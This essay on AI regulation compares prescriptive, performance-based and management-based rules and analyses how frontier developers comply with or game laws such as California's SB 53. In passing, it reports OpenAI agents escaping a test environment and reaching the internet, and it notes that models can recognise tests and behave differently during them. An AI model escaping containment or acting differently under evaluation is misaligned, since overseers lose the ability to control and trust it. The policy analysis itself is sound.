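There isn't much point in choosing flexible rules to avoid a fight if companies accept them only because the rules achieve nothing. The best evidence that a management-based rule can work comes from American factories. During the 1990s, 14 states required plants to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Most of these states let companies decide whether to carry out their plans.

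Lori Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan cut their reported toxic releases by nearly 30% more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. The effect disappeared after about six years, perhaps because companies had used up the cheap improvements.

The plants reported these figures themselves, and a plant could stop reporting a chemical once its use fell below a threshold, so some of the reduction may not have been real. Still, the laws seem to have had some effect without telling any plant what to change. Coglianese and Crum also cite evidence that foodborne illness fell after the United States required hazard planning for some foods, so the paperwork that small firms disliked may have helped.

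Both examples involve harms that a company can measure fairly easily, such as pounds of a chemical. A factory also saves money when it finds and stops solvent waste, whereas an AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to give up sales. A duty to plan could therefore have less effect on AI developers.

Performance-based rules have failed in at least two ways, one of which is cheating on the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a precise limit on nitrogen oxides, which officials checked with a standard driving test in a laboratory. The company wrote software that recognized the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned up the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on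 board, and Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Carmakers could meet the emissions limit with any technology they liked, but they knew exactly how officials would test for compliance. Volkswagen could cheat on the test, so it didn't need to oppose the standard publicly. An AI developer that accepts a performance target without complaint may likewise have found a way around the test, or it may have found a safe way to meet the target.

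New Zealand's national building code was performance-based, but its targets were too vague. In the early 1990s, it replaced detailed local rules that the industry had criticized as costly and inconsistent. Under the new code, walls had to provide "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside, for example. Builders started using new kinds of cladding and untreated timber, and many of their houses let in water and rotted. An official estimate in 2009 put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

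The code had required the right result, but a leak could take years to show. By then, the builder might have closed down, leaving the owner to pay. Private certifiers could approve building work, and because they competed for builders' business, they had reason to be lenient. Parliament tightened the system in 2004 and introduced licensing for builders. Several American proposals would also let frontier developers choose their own evaluators, and the harm from a model could appear long after an evaluator had been paid.

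### What carries over to frontier AI

AI companies could defeat a flexible rule the same way carmakers did. A developer could publish a vague safety framework, follow it perfectly, and later argue that frameworks don't reduce risk and the law should be repealed. Regulators could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for the framework, which would make the rule more prescriptive but also harder to comply with in name only.

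Delay would be an even more effective tactic in AI than it was for carmakers. They held off rules requiring passive restraints for over a decade, but the rules were still useful when they arrived because people in crashes were still hitting windshields. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a company that delays a rule by two years could avoid it for several generations of models. Developers who can postpone a rule also have less reason to attack its form.

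People paid for airbags because airbags protected them and their families. Safeguards on AI models are harder to sell this way. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims won't be its customers, and a buyer gains little by paying extra to protect strangers. Some businesses may still prefer a supplier with a good safety record, but developers can't count on demand to make an expensive safeguard a selling point.

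The offshore oil industry's experience suggests that a serious AI accident would make developers accept rules they now oppose, whether prescriptive or performance-based. But a developer can't recall weights it has published, whereas oil companies could inspect a damaged platform and change the others, and a carmaker can recall a faulty airbag.

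## Do developers comply once a rule is in force, and which rules are easiest to game?

Developers can still resist a rule after it becomes law, by complying only on paper or by quietly breaking it. A company's earlier support for a bill may therefore mean only that it expected to satisfy the rule without changing anything.

The longest American record of compliance is still short, because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. The most detailed evidence about what developers publish comes from one company, Anthropic, which let outsiders check some of its claims.

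### When a fine is worth paying

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule when complying costs less than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the company will comply only if that costs less than $500,000.

An expected penalty of $500,000 is very little for a frontier developer. In the earlier illustration of delay costs, the developer earned about $8.2 million a day from a new model, so the penalty equals about an hour and a half of sales. If a promised safety test would delay a launch by a week and the developer would lose that week's sales, keeping the promise would cost about $57 million, more than 100 times the expected penalty.

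The same fine can also deter violations of some duties much more than others, because some violations are much easier to detect. All the figures here except the fine are invented.

| Duty | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 100% | $1 million | $300,000 | Comply |
| Delay a launch for a week to finish a promised test | 50% | $500,000 | $57 million | Break the rule |
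| Publish an honest but alarming risk estimate | 5% | $50,000 | $5 million in lost sales | Break the rule |

A $1 million fine may be enough to make every developer publish a framework, but far too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise in it.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's bill originally had penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offenses, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but the signed law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The newspaper calculated that California's maximum fine for an incident that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per person. That figure makes the law look slightly weaker than it is, since victims could also sue for damages. The EU's maximum fine is much larger. It would be more than $1 billion for Anthropic, so even a 1% chance of paying it means an expected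 fine of over $10 million.

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message, and that companies would have no reason to comply without one. The calculation supports her claim only for duties that are cheap to comply with.

### What the calculation leaves out

A fine is usually a small part of what a company stands to lose. If a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue lost 0.1% of its sales after a scandal, it would lose $40 million. At a 50% chance of detection, that adds $20 million to the expected penalty, 40 times as much as the fine. But the developer loses those sales only if customers hear about the violation and care about it. A bank choosing an AI supplier might, while someone using a free chatbot probably won't.

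Employees affect both how likely a violation is to be discovered and how much it hurts the company. They often know about a violation before any official does, and a company that loses its best safety researchers over a broken promise can't easily replace them. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees in critical safety roles.

Lawsuits and court orders under other laws could cost far more than SB 53's fines. Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company hid serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Eight more state attorneys general sued in October 2026. These suits are about ChatGPT's users rather than catastrophic risk, and no court has ruled on the allegations. But a court can order a company to change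 its product, while the state can only seek a fine under SB 53.

The calculation also assumes that companies break rules on purpose. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons hadn't run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. If it was an oversight, a larger fine would have helped only by making the company check its systems more carefully.

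### The record under SB 53

Developers that already had a safety framework had to do little to meet the duty to publish one. To comply, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, and kept its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A company that separates its documents this way can break a promise in the voluntary one without necessarily breaking the law.

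It is harder to tell whether developers have reported the incidents they should. Their reports to California's emergency services office are confidential, and the office doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

The law also leaves out some serious accidents. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. Nobody has reported any injuries from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so that clause probably didn't apply. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that California law didn't require it to report the attack.

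In a joint letter with other states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) nevertheless complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The agents had escaped through a software flaw and reached the internet.

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

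OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report released with the model.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked this ability, since an older, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the framework's wording was unambiguous.

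OpenAI may well have always intended this reading, but the timing is a problem either way. A promise can hardly delay a release if the developer can explain what it means on the day the model comes out. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plans and change them.

The California attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint is still an untested allegation. But it does show that, under the law, OpenAI can no longer answer such a group by saying that its framework is voluntary, as it could have before 2026.

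### How Anthropic understated its acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where Anthropic makes two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

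In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

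METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two versions. It gets access to models from developers but accepts no payment from them. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

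"Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but readers would have learned much more from "about 2, and possibly higher". The difference also mattered because Anthropic had tied new security and monitoring measures to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it.

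METR published its findings on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests the outside review had some influence, though Anthropic had also been working on its own analysis.

Nobody has shown that the August report broke SB 53, which excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. METR could make the comparison only because Anthropic voluntarily gave it about 11 weeks of access to internal data. California doesn't require outside audits, so a developer that never gave such access could publish the same sentence with very little risk of detection.

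Even after this review, the public can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

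Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would make the danger worse. That is a good reason to hide some details, but a company that just wanted less scrutiny would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which details deserved protection. SB 53 doesn't help much because it gives the state no authority to review what developers redact from their safety plans.

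Anthropic hasn't always used its power over outside reviews. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), the company could have vetoed or redacted their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can evidently improve what a developer publishes, at least when the developer cooperates.

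### Deception law and the Federal Trade Commission

Laws other than SB 53 also apply to what developers say. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that mislead consumers about something that matters to their decisions, whether the claim is in a legally required framework, a voluntary policy or an advertisement. It doesn't need an AI-specific law to do this.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it also asked for marketing materials, which would let officials compare what the companies knew with what they told customers.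 The FTC hasn't accused either company of deception.

Deception law could address the weakness that Anthropic's two documents expose. A company that moves an ambitious promise out of its legal framework still can't safely advertise the promise while ignoring it. A statement can also be deceptive even if every word is literally true.

But the FTC would have trouble using this power against a misleading risk report. It would have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot based on what its developer says about research acceleration. For a first offense, the agency usually gets an order to stop rather than a fine, though it can seek large penalties if the company violates the order. Deception law also doesn't apply to a company that is honest about having poor safeguards.

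### How companies can game each type of rule

Every type of rule has its own weakness. Suppose a legislature wants to prevent models from helping people make biological weapons.

A developer can comply with a prescriptive rule that requires a particular test by running the test badly. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a developer that tries once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing worrying. With 100 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 0.6%. The regulator could require 100 attempts, but the developer could still use poor prompts or give the model too little time, and the regulator would have to add to the rule to prevent each trick.

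A performance-based rule with a pass mark gives the developer a reason to train to the test. If a model scores too high on dangerous questions, the developer can train it to refuse similar questions until it passes, but someone who words the request differently might still get an answer. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions test in much the same way. Regulators can make training to the test harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models can also recognize some tests and behave differently during them. This weakens any rule based on measured results.

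The easiest way to game a management-based rule is to write a plan too vague to violate. "We will apply appropriate safeguards before release" commits a developer to almost nothing, whereas "we will not release a model until outside experts fail to misuse it for 200 hours" gives an auditor something to check. A precise promise can also be weak if the developer takes the measurements itself. When the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a company with a threshold of 2 can easily settle on an honest but convenient estimate just below it.

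Developers may respond to a disclosure rule with text that is accurate but uninformative. A developer can publish favorable results in detail, describe bad ones in general terms and redact the rest. It can also bury an important result in a very long document. Length alone isn't evidence of this, however. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found almost all 186 pages of Anthropic's August report meaningfully new, and thought the company had revealed alarming facts that it didn't have to. A legislature could limit selective reporting by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of results in the same format.

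Management-based rules without minimum standards are probably the easiest to game, because a company can write a weak plan without violating them. A prescriptive rule requires a company to do something an inspector can verify, though the required action may be useless. A performance-based rule with secret tests run by outsiders is likely the hardest to game, but it needs a test that measures real danger, and regulators often don't have one.

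### Whether enforceable promises get weaker

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving the promise out. Suppose two developers test their models equally well, but only one promises in writing to do so before every release. If both skip the test once, only the developer that made the promise can be fined, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

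The law makes it fairly easy for a large developer to lower a promise in its framework. The developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so the main deterrent is embarrassment.

Developers have weakened some of their promises, but not clearly because of the law. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its revised Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Newsom signed SB 53 five months later, so competition is a much better explanation than the threat of a fine.

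Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. We would expect this timing if legal enforcement discourages promises. But the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so breaking it might not have led to a fine under SB 53. The change also fits the company's apparent view that it should slow down only if its rivals do.

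The same revision committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports, in place of an earlier promise about its conduct. The change left the company freer to continue training, but the reports have been informative. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed the missing biological-weapons filters and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

By August, Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Thezvi describes the new definitions as more detailed. If companies were simply trying to avoid commitments they could break, we would expect vaguer definitions. But a more detailed definition could still set a higher threshold, so the added detail doesn't prove that the promises became stronger.

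These revisions are too few to show whether promises become weaker once they are enforceable. A better test would compare all covered developers' frameworks before and after SB 53, counting the commitments whose breach an auditor could prove. If that number fell in the legally required frameworks but not in voluntary policies, the law would probably be the cause.

### Whether the most accepted rules change the least

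So far, developers seem to have most easily accepted the rules that changed their conduct least. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The clearest changes in 2026, such as Anthropic's revised statements about its research, followed outside reviews that SB 53 didn't require.

This is partly inevitable, because a rule that copies current practice changes little and costs little, so few companies fight it. The same would be true of a prescriptive rule that required a test every developer already ran. Such a rule can still be useful if it stops companies from dropping a practice when competition increases, but that benefit won't be visible until a developer wants to drop one.

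Acceptance isn't proof that a rule is empty, either. British oil companies, for example, accepted safety cases and still spent heavily on improvements.

Illinois's audit law will be a better test than SB 53, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it and it will give outsiders access that few of them have now. If the first audits in 2028 find that companies broke their promises and the companies then correct their conduct, developers will have accepted a rule that changed what they do. If companies rewrite their frameworks in 2027 so that there is little left to audit, their support for the law will look like much weaker evidence that they accept such rules.
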